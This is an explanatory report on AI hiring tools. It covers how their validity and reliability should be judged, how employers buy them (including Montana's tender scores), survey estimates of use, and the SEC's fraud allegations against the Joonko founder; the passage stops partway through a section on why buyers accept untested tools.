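# AI hiring tools without validity evidence: how they are bought and why employers accept them

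## What counts as evidence that a hiring tool works

AI hiring tools are software products that score, rank or filter job applicants. Many employers buy them from specialist vendors and use them before a recruiter or manager has spoken to any applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that over 90 percent of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, give a similar figure but qualify it with the word "allegedly". Wide use is not evidence that the products pick better workers. Psychologists who study employment tests established long ago what would count as evidence, and their concepts apply as much to new software as to paper-and-pencil tests.

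### One application, step by step

A graduate might apply for a trainee post at a large British company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives these figures as an example in its *Key findings* from talks with more than 30 employers. Her form and résumé would go into an applicant-tracking system, the software that employers use to receive, store and sort applications.

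The application form begins with yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. These are known in the trade as "kill questions" because a wrong answer ends the application. Software then searches her résumé and written answers for certain words, skills or qualifications and produces a score. If she is still being considered, she may play online games, fill in a personality questionnaire or record answers to interview questions, each of which produces another score. If she scores high enough, she goes on to the hiring manager. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that if she falls below the threshold, the employer may reject her before a human recruiter has looked at the application.

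Employers differ in which of these steps they automate. The ICO saw the tools used mostly for jobs that attract large numbers of applicants and in graduate recruitment, where résumés are similar. In *Recruitment rewired*, the report on the same talks, the ICO concluded that many employers were probably relying on software decisions without meaningful human involvement, although many did not think they were making automated decisions.

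### What the products do

Six types of product recur on the market.

- Résumé screening software picks out words, skills, qualifications or past employers from an application and turns them into a score or a pass.
- Candidate matching software compares each applicant's profile with a job listing and reports how well they match. Manatal, one of two products in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), an investigation by a British campaign group, also adds to the profiles by scraping applicants' public social media.
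- Some products infer personality from text. SHRM, the US-based Society for Human Resource Management, describes one from the vendor Talent Select AI that estimates personality and motivation from the words in an interview transcript.
- Game-based assessments record how an applicant plays, down to clicks and response times, and calculate a score from the record.
- Scored video or voice interviews put the same questions to every applicant. The software scores the words of the answers and, in some products, the voice or the face.
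- In screening by large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, a recruiter or vendor gives the model a job description and a pile of résumés and asks for scores or a ranking. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use a general-purpose model just as it comes.

Vendors sell all six as AI, but a buyer can learn very little from that label about a tool's method and nothing about whether it works. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the professional body for psychologists who study behaviour at work, defines AI in its 2022 statement on AI in hiring as "a broad range of technologies and statistical techniques". That definition covers neural networks and also linear regression, which is older than the computer. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) searched for vendors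 of algorithmic assessments and found 45 companies that worked at the screening stage. They excluded 22 because those companies either used no obvious predictive technology or offered no explicit assessment.

The vendor pymetrics, which was acquired in 2022, offered 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 people already employed in the role from random profiles in its own database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the records of about 4 million applications, report that the average position drew 2,404 applications and that the software did not recommend about 42 percent of them. They treat that outcome as a rejection because no employer could read so many applications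 by hand. Job performance could affect this procedure only through the client's choice of which employees to train the model on.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score. An employer who reads a score of 0.8 as a sign that someone will do the job well needs evidence for that reading. A test can be valid for one job and not another. For example, a typing test may be valid for hiring court reporters but useless for hiring their managers. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) applies the same reasoning to games and video interviews. Each can measure many different characteristics, so no format is valid in general.

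The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which were still in the US Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, recognise three traditional forms of evidence. Under the code's *General standards for validity studies*, an employer may rely on any of them.

Criterion validity is the correlation between a tool's scores and a measured outcome, such as job performance or time in the job. A phone company could score everyone it hires as a salesperson, wait a year and compare the scores with what each person sold. A tool has content validity when its tasks resemble the work, such as writing and repairing code for a programming job. Construct validity concerns a characteristic that nobody can observe directly. A hospital that gives applicants for ward manager a leadership questionnaire needs evidence that the questionnaire measures leadership and that the job requires it.

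SIOP now treats validity as a single concept with several sources of evidence. The evidence for AI products is mostly criterion-related because, as Tippins explained in her 2023 testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a model may use hundreds or thousands of variables, too many for experts to compare with the job one by one. She also warned about models that sort applicants by whether they resemble a group of "good" employees, which is how pymetrics built its models. Without further evidence, she said, an employer should not read such scores as predictions of job performance. Current employees may share a university, a hobby or a manner that got them hired but does not affect how well they work.

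Psychologists disagree about whether a correlation with job performance is enough evidence alone. Suppose coursework in theology is found to predict success in sales. Some psychologists would use the result even without an explanation, though they would welcome one. Others would not trust the score without a job analysis, a systematic study of a job's tasks and the skills they require. Tippins and colleagues give an example that supports the second view. Past leadership experience may correlate with managers' performance ratings partly because men get more chances to lead and also receive higher ratings, so a model that appears to measure skill could be measuring gender. An unexplained correlation is still better evidence than no correlation, but a buyer has less reason to expect it to hold for future applicants.

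### Reading a correlation

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, every rise in the tool's score goes with a proportionate rise in performance; at 0, the score gives no straight-line guide to performance; below 0, higher scorers tend to do worse. To calculate it, one takes each person's distance from the average score and from the average performance, both in standard deviations (a measure of how widely a group spreads around its average), multiplies the two distances and averages the products over all *n* people:

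*r* = (1/*n*) Σ (*z*<sub>score</sub> × *z*<sub>performance</sub>)

Someone who is high on both or low on both raises the total, and someone who is high on one and low on the other lowers it. If a tool scores five new employees 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a year later their manager rates them, in the same order, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, then *r* is 0.8.

Outside such toy examples, a figure that high should arouse suspicion. Tippins and colleagues write that psychologists would be highly sceptical of a correlation of 0.75 between a structured interview and overall job performance. Lower values can still be useful. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an *r* of 0.3 means that about 60 of every 100 people in the top half on the score are also in the top half on performance, against 50 if the two were unrelated. At an *r* of 0.5, about 67 are. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places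 can gain a good deal from an improvement of that size.

Machine learning adds two complications. First, vendors often report other measures, such as mean squared error, which buyers cannot compare directly with a correlation. Tippins's solution is to correlate the model's finished scores with a job outcome in the usual way. Second, a model with more variables than there are people in its training sample can fit chance patterns in that sample, so a figure counts only if it comes from people whose data were not used in training.

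A study can report "validity" without measuring job performance. Castleman and colleagues, who rightly complain that most research on language models in hiring tests fairness and skips validity, built a direct test. They took 186 job descriptions, had language models write a résumé that met each one's stated requirements, and then made variants with some required qualifications removed or some preferred ones added, so they knew which of two résumés was stronger. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the stronger résumé in 96 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Larger, newer models generally did better than smaller, older ones. Castleman and colleagues call this measure criterion validity, but in their own sense of the term, since they judged the résumés against the qualifications in the advertisement and the applicants were fictional. A screener that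 fails this test has a serious fault, but they acknowledge that one that passes has yet to be shown valid in real hiring.

### Reliability

A hiring tool is reliable if it gives a person consistent scores when they are measured again or when the input changes in ways irrelevant to the job. An applicant who repeats an assessment a week later should get roughly the same result.

In January and February 2026, Privacy International tested whether two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, score identical résumés consistently. Its staff set up ten identical job listings on each platform and sent each listing the same résumé under a different test applicant. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Because the résumés and listings were identical, these differences were noise, which limits validity. In classical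 test theory, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For example, a score with a reliability of 0.49 can have a correlation of at most 0.7 with any outcome.

Consistent scores are easy to produce and don't by themselves show that a hiring tool works. A program that counted the letters in an applicant's surname would return the same number every time. Recalculating a score from the same data is also different from measuring the person again. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game record and reused it for applications over the next 330 days, so a given model would score that applicant identically throughout, even if the applicant would have played differently a month later.

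Tippins and colleagues note that human interviewers in everyday hiring often disagree with one another, and that software can score interviews more consistently. They found the evidence on reading emotions from faces much more mixed. They also note that some vendors update their models continually, so an applicant who qualifies today might not qualify tomorrow with the same answers.

### Prediction, equal treatment and speed

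Sales material tends to run three questions together. Does the tool predict performance? Does it treat groups alike? Does it save time?

Speed is the easiest benefit of a hiring tool to demonstrate. Tippins and colleagues mention an employer that received 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs. Reading them at one minute each would take more than 1,000 staff days, and almost any automatic filter would remove most of that work.

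Checks of how a hiring tool treats different groups usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step. Across all pymetrics positions combined, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 58.3 percent for White applicants, 56.8 for Hispanic, 53.3 for Asian and 52.5 for Black applicants, close enough to satisfy the usual US rule of thumb. When they examined positions separately, about one in ten showed adverse impact on Black applicants, a gap large enough to draw scrutiny under US guidelines. They did not measure whether the game scores predicted anything about work, which would require data on job outcomes as well as the 4 million applications and their recommendations.

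A hiring tool's speed, validity and adverse impact are separate properties. Tippins and colleagues observe that a random-number generator can quickly cut down a huge pool of applicants without adverse impact, yet has no validity. Oswald makes the same point with a coin flip in a SHRM summary of advice to employers. A filter on home postcode is fast, but it may have no connection with the work and can shut out whole ethnic groups because neighbourhoods differ in ethnic makeup. A long reasoning test that a psychologist gives to one applicant at a time may predict performance, but it takes hours and may pass some groups at much lower rates. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that traditional assessments have some predictive value and often disadvantage minorities. A panel that reads every résumé carefully may treat all groups alike, but it saves no time, and if its members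 agree no better than chance, its judgments predict nothing.

Employers told the ICO that the tools brought faster hiring, more engaged applicants who did better in the final stages, and staff who stayed longer. Faster hiring concerns efficiency, and doing well in a final interview shows that two steps of the hiring process agree. Only the retention claim concerns an outcome on the job, and the regulator recorded it as the employers' own account without examining outcomes itself.

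### What the profession asks for

SIOP's general standard is its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association approved as authoritative guidelines. SIOP's 2022 statement applies the same approach to AI and lists five minimum requirements. Scores should be fair and unbiased, accurately predict performance or another relevant outcome, and be consistent when a person retakes the assessment. The content and scoring should relate clearly to the job. The developer should document every step and decision so that others can check the work.

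Tippins and colleagues had listed 11 concerns the year before, including missing job analysis, weak evidence of validity and reliability, models that change after validation, and the use of data that applicants do not control. They did not single out a vendor, and they left many of their questions open. For many of the new assessments, they found little or no information about how the developers had built them or whether they improved on traditional tests.

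These professional standards are not law, and SIOP cannot fine a vendor or stop a sale. In the United States, the legal duty to validate under the Uniform Guidelines generally applies only where a procedure has adverse impact. Tippins told the commission that professional practice requires validation in every case, because without it an employer does not know whether the procedure has any value.

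### "Not shown to work" and "shown not to work"

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors, including their white papers and webinars. Thirteen vendors offered no information about validation. The other five offered anything from a statement that validation had taken place to several published studies. Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public material and say that the vendors may have been doing more privately, so the search doesn't establish whether the 13 vendors' tools worked.

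To show that a tool does not work, someone has to compare its scores with a sound measure of job performance, among enough people, and find a correlation at or near zero. Partial evidence against a tool is easier to get. Privacy International's varying scores show a defect in two products as they stood in early 2026, but not that the scores carried no information about the applicants. Claims in a tool's favour need the same care. Talent Select AI told SHRM that its method rests partly on a validation study with 66,000 participants, but a buyer would still need to know what the study compared the scores with.

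A buyer should drop a tool that has been shown not to work. If the evidence is merely missing, the buyer can ask the vendor for it or collect it, and should not rely on the scores until then. The recruiters whom the software would replace deserve the same scrutiny, because an employer that rejects an untested tool and goes back to skimming résumés may be returning to a method that nobody has tested either.

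## How hiring tools are sold and bought

An employer can buy a hiring tool from a specialist vendor or switch on scoring in the applicant-tracking system it already uses. Buying a separate tool gives the employer several natural occasions to ask for validity evidence, but there may be none when it switches on a feature, because no new purchase takes place.

### The steps of a purchase

Employers often buy AI hiring tools because they receive too many applications. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that employers now consider the volume too large for staff to handle in the traditional way, and that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) links the spread of AI interviews to applicants' use of AI. In CPA Practice Advisor's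 *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026), Eva Chan of the résumé-building company Resume Genius says employers "can no longer tell who someone is on paper".

Software that reads résumés faster deals with the volume of applications, but it can't recover information that résumés no longer contain. To get that information, Chan recommends live problem-solving, structured interviews and work samples.

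How an employer describes its hiring problem affects the rest of the purchase. If it asks for fewer applications to read, any filter meets the request. If it asks for sales staff who sell more or stay longer, vendors have to explain how their scores relate to sales or time in the job. A request for validity evidence therefore belongs in the first written list of requirements, before any vendor demonstrates its product.

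HR may not control the purchase of a hiring tool. In December 2025, SHRM surveyed HR professionals for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. They reported that HR departments seldom lead the introduction of AI, and that IT, legal and compliance departments or mixed task forces usually do. In 52 percent of organisations, HR had no part in overall AI strategy. The survey covered all kinds of AI and asked who led its introduction, so it is only a rough guide to who holds the budget for a hiring tool. Still, few IT managers or lawyers are trained to read a validation study. *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Employment Tools from Vendors*, a guide for HR leaders, warns that organisations often lack the expertise to vet these products and advises them to consult someone who knows test development.

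At the demonstration, the vendor typically loads a job advertisement and some sample applicants and shows how the software ranks them. Buyers can judge whether the software runs and whether their recruiters would find it easy to use, but a sensible-looking ranking is not evidence of how well the applicants would do the job, particularly if the vendor chose them. The *How to Evaluate* guide tells buyers to get technical reports on how the developer built the assessment, the job analysis behind it and its validation. A buyer who has those reports before the demonstration can ask a specialist to read them and question the vendor on the day.

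Buyers also look for reference customers. When Mississippi State University invited bids in October 2025 for software to handle recruitment, training and performance management, it said it preferred a system "in use by similar Universities and proven to operate effectively over time". Another university can say whether the software crashes, whether staff like it and how quickly the vendor answers calls. It can comment on validity only if it has compared scores with job performance, so a buyer should ask each reference customer whether it has made that comparison, for which jobs and with what result.

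Buyers then send vendors questionnaires about security and privacy. HR professionals in SHRM's survey named privacy and security as the main technical barrier to wider use of AI, along with a lack of skills in HR. Buyers of cloud software can use established security checks. In June 2026, for example, a US Air Force purchasing unit awarded a contract for software from HireVue, a vendor best known for video interviews. According to a summary by Govly, a site that republishes government contract notices, the software is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Many agencies can rely on one authorisation because they all use the same software, but validity evidence is harder to share because it is specific to a job.

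The Air Force contract also shows how a buyer can skip comparing products. It was a "sole source/brand name" award, meaning the unit specified HireVue from the start and accepted no competing products. The notice came with a redacted justification for the lack of competition. The contract runs for one year, with options for four more.

Some buyers run a pilot before they sign. In a few weeks, they can measure how many hours recruiters save, how many applicants drop out and whether the software gives the same applicant the same score twice. Finding out how well new staff do their jobs takes longer, and if a pilot ends in 20 hires, the correlation between their scores and job performance would be very imprecise even a year later. The *How to Evaluate* guide tells employers to require a validity study in their own organisation. A buyer can start one during the pilot by storing the scores, provided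 someone has agreed to collect performance data later.

After signing the contract, the buyer has less leverage over the vendor and often stops evaluating the tool. In SHRM's survey, 56 percent of respondents said their organisations did not formally measure the success of their AI investments. Those that did mostly measured productivity, cost savings, decision-making and employee satisfaction.

It is hard to establish how many buyers request validity evidence at any of these steps. According to the *How to Evaluate* guide, organisations tend to trust vendors and copy what others are doing instead. *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear?* (2026), published by the recruiting trade site ERE, urges recruiters to demand evidence tied to actual job performance and then verify it with their own workforce data. This advice suggests that such requests are far from routine,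 but neither publication counted how many buyers make them.

### Scoring that arrives with the applicant-tracking system

An AI score can also appear in software that recruiters have used for years. An employer subscribes to an applicant-tracking system, and the vendor releases a new version that shows a match score beside each applicant's name. The employer reviewed security, called references and negotiated the contract when it bought the system, perhaps before the score existed. Depending on the product, an administrator may only have to change a setting to turn the score on.

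The *How to Evaluate* guide warns that recruiters may rely too heavily on such tools because the system presents the results automatically. A recruiter who sees "92 percent match" before opening a résumé no longer reads it with an open mind. The guide says that employers should validate these features too, ideally against job performance and at least against recruiters' judgments of the same applications. That minimum is weak, because software that agrees with recruiters can probably replace some of their reading but will also repeat their mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the applicants recruiters favour do better work.

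When no purchase prompts an employer to ask for validity evidence, it has to decide for itself when to ask. The obvious times are when the feature is switched on and at the subscription's renewal, when the vendor could again lose a sale.

### Montana's purchase of a recruiting system

Private employers rarely publish how they chose a product, but governments sometimes have to. Montana's records show how an organisation can acquire AI screening as one part of a much larger system. Starbridge, a company that tracks public tenders, reports in *Discover opportunities months before the RFP drops* that Montana wanted a comprehensive system to modernise recruitment across the state government. The state's procurement division ran the tender for its human resources division. State of Montana's *Request For Proposal (RFP) Template*, which agencies adapt for such purchases, includes reminders about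 IT terms, vendors' financial stability and product demonstrations.

Sixteen companies made offers. State of Montana's *Notice of Intent to Award* lists their scores and comments from five evaluators. The evaluators first marked the written proposals, for up to 10,475 points. The five companies with the highest marks then demonstrated their products for up to 500 more points. Two of them, Fusion Objects and Payroll Cloud, scored 225 and were eliminated. The state then scored the prices of the remaining three and added a bonus for bidders that certified compliance with its equal-pay order.

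| What the state scored | Maximum | Avature | Carahsoft | Infor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job requests, career sites, offers and onboarding | 2,750 | 2,563 | 2,460 | 2,460 |
| Candidate management and selection | 875 | 850 | 820 | 720 |
| Integration with the PeopleSoft HR system | 1,000 | 925 | 920 | 800 |
| Role-based security | 1,000 | 906 | 930 | 739 |
| Analytics | 1,000 | 950 | 750 | 800 |
| User and administrator experience, implementation and support | 3,600 | 3,375 | 3,130 | 3,230 |
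| Company experience and staff résumés | 250 | 224 | 215 | 215 |
| Product demonstration | 500 | 300 | 400 | 375 |
| Cost | 3,658 | 3,344.4 | 3,658 | 3,321.8 |
| Equal-pay bonus | 730 | 730 | 730 | 0 |
| Total | 15,363 | 14,167.4 | 14,013 | 12,660.8 |

Avature came first, 154.4 points ahead of Carahsoft, a reseller that offered Oracle's recruiting software. Under the State of Montana's *RFP General Information*, the highest-scoring bidder receives the contract for signature. If that bidder does not accept all the material requirements, the state may turn to the next bidder or cancel the tender.

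Validity evidence had no separate scoring line, so a bidder could not earn points specifically for showing that its rankings predicted job performance. Such evidence fit best under "candidate management and selection", which carried less than 6 percent of the points and also covered tasks like scheduling interviews. The state's detailed requirements may have included validity under one of the broad headings. A separate line for validity, worth as much as the demonstration, could have changed the order of the top two bidders.

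The evaluators noticed AI features and liked them. One described the screening offered by Aspire HR, a bidder, as "AI assisted - positive". Evaluators praised Avature's AI ranking, its controls on AI screening and its "bias mitigation", and one was impressed by the "great ai functionality" in its demonstration. Another recorded that GovernmentJobs.com had no AI tools available. In their comments, the evaluators mostly assessed how fully each company described its features, and they repeatedly marked companies down for answers that lacked detail. A bidder did well by explaining clearly that its software could rank applicants, regardless of how well it ranked them.

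Well-known customers also impressed the evaluators, who noted that Avature served the US Postal Service and 22 percent of the Fortune 500. Having such customers added little to the formal score, since company experience and staff résumés together carried 250 points.

Montana needed a system that could publish vacancies, send offers and pass data to its personnel records, and it checked those functions in detail. Ranking was a small part of the purchase, but it may matter most to an applicant whom the software puts near the bottom of the list. Carahsoft's bid promised quarterly updates, and GovernmentJobs.com was still developing its AI, so customers of a system like that could receive scoring later without holding another tender.

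Reporters have found other public purchases through similar records. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, The Markup, a US news organisation, used a government spending database to find agencies that had bought HireVue, then filed public-records requests to learn how the agencies used it. SamSearch's *Virginia Implements AI Hiring Solutions with HireVue and TestGorilla* reports that Virginia had a $300,000 contract with HireVue for applicant tracking and virtual interviews, and that the state's motor-vehicle department used the platform to screen applicants for customer service jobs. An employer's own purchase file would usually contain more than either source, including any validation report the vendor supplied.

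### How many employers use AI in hiring

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give estimates from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten for the share of employers that use AI in hiring. SHRM's survey from December 2025 is at the low end, with 27 percent of respondents working in organisations that used AI for recruiting and 39 percent in organisations that used it in HR. Larger organisations were more likely to use AI in HR, from 33 percent of those with fewer than 100 employees to 60 percent of those with at least 5,000. SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in the main text but 1,722 in its description of the method.

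Other surveys produced higher figures:

- Research by Ipsos and Google found that half of HR executives used AI in hiring, as Mallett (2025) reported in *Study: Half of HR Execs Using AI to Hire Top Talent*.
- Resume.org, a résumé-building site, asked 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices. In HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*, the figure from that August 2025 survey is 57 percent of companies.
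- In March 2026, 73 percent of 1,000 US HR employees said that they used AI in hiring decisions, according to MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*.
- Resume Genius has published two figures for 2026. Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, gives 79 percent from a poll of 1,000 hiring managers, while CPA Practice Advisor later reported 87 percent.

The surveys differ in their questions as well as their results. An employer that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements uses AI "somewhere in hiring", even though the chatbot doesn't score applicants. Surveys of hiring managers also count people rather than employers, and large employers have many hiring managers, while a small firm may hire nobody in a given year. Several of the highest figures come from companies that sell help with résumés and have a commercial interest in the subject. SHRM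 drew its respondents from its own research panel and did not weight the results to match employers in general.

The share of employers that use AI to judge applicants is more relevant, and it is smaller. In the Resume Genius poll that Bramwell describes, 35 percent mentioned screening or ranking résumés or applications. In Resume.org's figures, 79 percent of the companies that used AI had it review résumés, which implies about 45 percent of all companies. Stealth Agents quotes an earlier SHRM survey in which 44 percent of organisations with AI in recruiting used it to screen résumés. If that share still held among the 27 percent in SHRM's latest survey, about 12 percent of all organisations would be screening résumés with AI. In a survey of 1,600 HR professionals that SHRM reported, the assessment company SHL also found a figure of 12 percent, but for AI-based assessments.

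These estimates are hard to reconcile with the over 90 percent reported in Bommasani and colleagues' study, unless "algorithms" there includes simple keyword filters and yes/no questions. Employers may also not realise that a feature of their applicant-tracking system is AI. It is safe to conclude that some kind of automated screening is common among large employers, and that nobody has a precise count of those using AI scores.

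WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents to the MyPerfectResume survey said AI rejected applicants before a human had reviewed them. In Resume.org's survey, 74 percent of those whose companies used AI said it had improved the quality of their hires. SHRM's finding that employers seldom formally measure success suggests that few respondents could support this opinion with data.

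### What vendors publish

A buyer checking a product before calling the vendor will start with the vendor's website. Raghavan and colleagues checked the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019, and their results let us compare what the vendors said about bias with what they said about validation.

The researchers started with the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a business database, and added 22 companies from two industry reports. They excluded companies without an English-language website and those whose products did not fit the study or were too poorly described, which left 18. They did not request demonstrations because they wanted to know what information was public.

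Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias or legal compliance, but eight of them made only a general mention of bias. Five vendors mentioned validation. ActiView and Plum.io only asserted that they had validated their products, Koru gave some description of its validation, pymetrics offered a small case study, and Good&Co published several studies. Those studies supported Good&Co's personality questionnaire and compared its scores across demographic groups, but Raghavan and colleagues found no similar support for the algorithm that used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit".

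The list excludes much of the market. It favours young companies that had attracted investors, and 14 of the 18 had 50 employees or fewer. Older test publishers and makers of large applicant-tracking systems may have published more than these companies, or less. Raghavan and colleagues say their findings apply to one moment and that practices may have changed since. The count is more than seven years old and predates the use of large language models to read résumés.

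More recent observations are similar, though they don't include counts. Josh Bersin, an HR technology analyst, told SHRM that most of the testing he had seen vendors do was for discrimination, and that very few of the systems had been "tested for performance yet". ERE wrote in January 2026 that vendors often call their tools "bias-reducing" or "predictive" without publishing validity evidence for particular jobs or following up on the people hired.

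### Reading the common claims

A list of famous customers, if accurate, shows only that large organisations bought something from the vendor, not that they bought the scoring feature, use it for similar jobs or have checked its results. Large companies can make mistakes too, and they may have chosen the product partly because of the other names on the list. For this reason, the *How to Evaluate* guide treats success stories and testimonials as a red flag when a vendor offers them as evidence of validity.

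The claim that a tool "reduces bias" is unclear without a comparison. The vendor might mean that the tool passes men and women at similar rates, that it produces smaller gaps between groups than human recruiters do, or that its developers removed some data from the model. HireVue and pymetrics described the third approach in 2019. They tested a model for gaps between groups, reduced or removed the influence of data closely correlated with group membership, and tested again. They said this could reduce the gap with little loss of predictive accuracy, but a buyer can assess that claim only if the vendor also reports how accurate the model was.

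Any result also depends on who took the test. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a tool may produce different gaps between demographic groups among recent graduates applying for sales jobs in Michigan than among people without a high-school diploma applying to stock warehouses in New York. Koru claimed that its assessment "does not show bias against women or minority respondents". If its scores were similar across groups, that would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the assessment predicts job performance, because random scores would also be similar across groups. Vendors now use these calculations, known as bias audits, as sales material.

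When a vendor calls its tool "compliant", it matters which law the vendor means. An employer can generally comply with the Uniform Guidelines without any validity evidence if its procedure has no adverse impact. Bersin described most such products as "EEOC-compliant but not 'performance validated'" (the EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces US law on job discrimination). A vendor also can't promise how its tool will affect a particular employer's applicants, and the employer remains legally responsible for its hiring decisions.

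"Accurate" can refer to almost anything the software does. A vendor may have measured how often it extracts the right job title from a résumé, how well it transcribes speech or how often it agrees with recruiters. If recruiters invite one applicant in 20 to an interview, a program that rejected everybody would agree with them 95 percent of the time. Even a figure for predicting job performance can mislead, because a vendor can publish its best study and leave out the ones that failed. The guide also warns about studies of paid volunteers from online survey platforms, who may differ from job applicants.

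Some vendors use the technical terms, but this is an improvement only if they also provide supporting documents. In 2019 HireVue promised "a highly valid, bias-mitigated assessment" on its website, yet Raghavan and colleagues recorded no information about validation there. Talent Select AI, the vendor that infers personality from interview transcripts, described its product to SHRM as a validated tool. It cited its own study and a large body of research linking personality and motivation to success at work. That research supports measuring those traits, but it can't establish that a program analysing interview answers measures them properly, so evidence for that has to come mostly from the vendor's own study.

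An employer can check a claim about hours saved by comparing recruiters' time before and after adopting the tool. The comparison should include time spent on work the tool creates. The *How to Evaluate* guide lists integrating the software, training staff, carrying out job analysis and validation, and answering questions from managers and applicants. Employers may also add steps because they don't fully trust the results. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by the software company Greenhouse, more than half of the employers had added an extra human interview, which slows hiring. However, about two-fifths of respondents said AI interviews had helped them find strong contenders they might have missed.

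### Joonko and false claims about AI

Sometimes the product does not do what its seller says. In June 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, sued Ilit Raz, founder and chief executive of the recruiting start-up Joonko. Federal prosecutors charged her with securities and wire fraud at the same time. The details that follow are allegations from the SEC's *Complaint* (2024).

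Raz founded Joonko in 2016. The company later offered to find "silver medalists", applicants from underrepresented groups who had reached a company's final round without getting the job. Joonko was supposed to identify them through its customers' applicant-tracking systems and automatically match them with vacancies at other customers. A 2019 presentation said the technology used "seven different AI algorithms", and in 2023 Raz described the matching as "automated from end to end". According to the SEC, Joonko did not use the processes she described and could not connect customers with candidates in that way.

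The SEC alleges that the business figures were also false. In 2022 Raz told investors that in 2021 Joonko had 153 companies and 185,000 active monthly candidates on its platform, and $2.2 million in annual recurring revenue. The SEC puts the revenue at no more than $100,000 and the number of candidates at "significantly fewer, if any". Raz later admitted to an investor that there had been no more than 30 companies.

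To support the story, Raz allegedly invented praise from large companies that had never been customers, including a testimonial that Joonko was "immeasurably effective" at attracting diverse candidates. When a large investment firm checked the company in early 2022, she gave it a false customer list and references from people whose companies were not customers. The firm invested at least $12 million. Later, as board members became suspicious, she produced edited bank statements and contracts with forged electronic signatures. She admitted the forgeries when an investor's representative confronted her in June 2023. She resigned, and Joonko filed for bankruptcy in May 2024.

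The SEC's head of enforcement called the scheme "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords" (SEC, 2024). The SEC says that at least 27 investors put in at least $21 million. *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives a total of $27 million.

The alleged victims were investors, and neither the SEC nor the prosecutors accuse Raz of defrauding employers. The case matters to employers because they also look at customer lists, testimonials and references, and a professional investor with millions of dollars at stake accepted all three. A buyer can protect itself by choosing which customers to call, reaching them through their own switchboards and asking to see the software work on the buyer's data.

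Those checks would help little in the more common case of a real product with no published validity evidence, because its customers exist, its software runs and its references are sincere. The vendor may never have claimed to have compared its scores with job performance, so there may be no lie about this to find. A lack of published evidence does not suggest fraud either, since the vendor may have a good study that it shows only to customers, or no buyer may ever have asked for one.

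## Why buyers accept tools without validity evidence

Employers want good staff, yet many buy screening tools without finding out whether the tools pick good staff. There are at least six explanations, and all of them could apply to a single purchase. Surveys and interviews support some of them, while others rest mainly on plausible reasoning. Much of the measured evidence concerns older selection methods, such as interviews and ability tests, and applies to AI tools only by analogy.

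### Employers never see how rejected applicants would have done

Suppose 500 people apply for 50 jobs, and 80 percent of the applicants would do well. The employer buys a tool and hires the 50 applicants it ranks highest, but no one knows that the tool ranks them at random. About 40 of the hires will do well, because about 80 percent of any random group of applicants would. A year later, a manager sees 40 good hires out of 50 and may conclude that the tool is right 80 percent of the time.

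The success rate among the 450 rejected applicants would show that the tool picks no better than chance. About 360 of them, or 80 percent again, would have done well, but they now work elsewhere and the employer never finds out. The manager also doesn't know that 80 percent was the rate to beat. If the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, and both followed a bell curve, about 46 of the 50 hires would do well. Chance can hide a difference of that size, because the random tool would produce 43 or more good hires nearly one time in five.

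The illusion is weaker when few applicants are suitable. If only 20 percent would do well, the random tool produces about 10 good hires and 40 poor ones. Somebody will notice the poor hires, though they may blame the applicants rather than the tool.

*Why don't they learn?* (2008), a commentary on managers' faith in their own judgment, describes this mechanism for human decisions but doesn't measure it. According to the commentary, managers often hear nothing about the people they rejected and probably assume they were right to do so. News about the people they hired may take a year or more to arrive and doesn't always reach the HR staff who took part in the decision.

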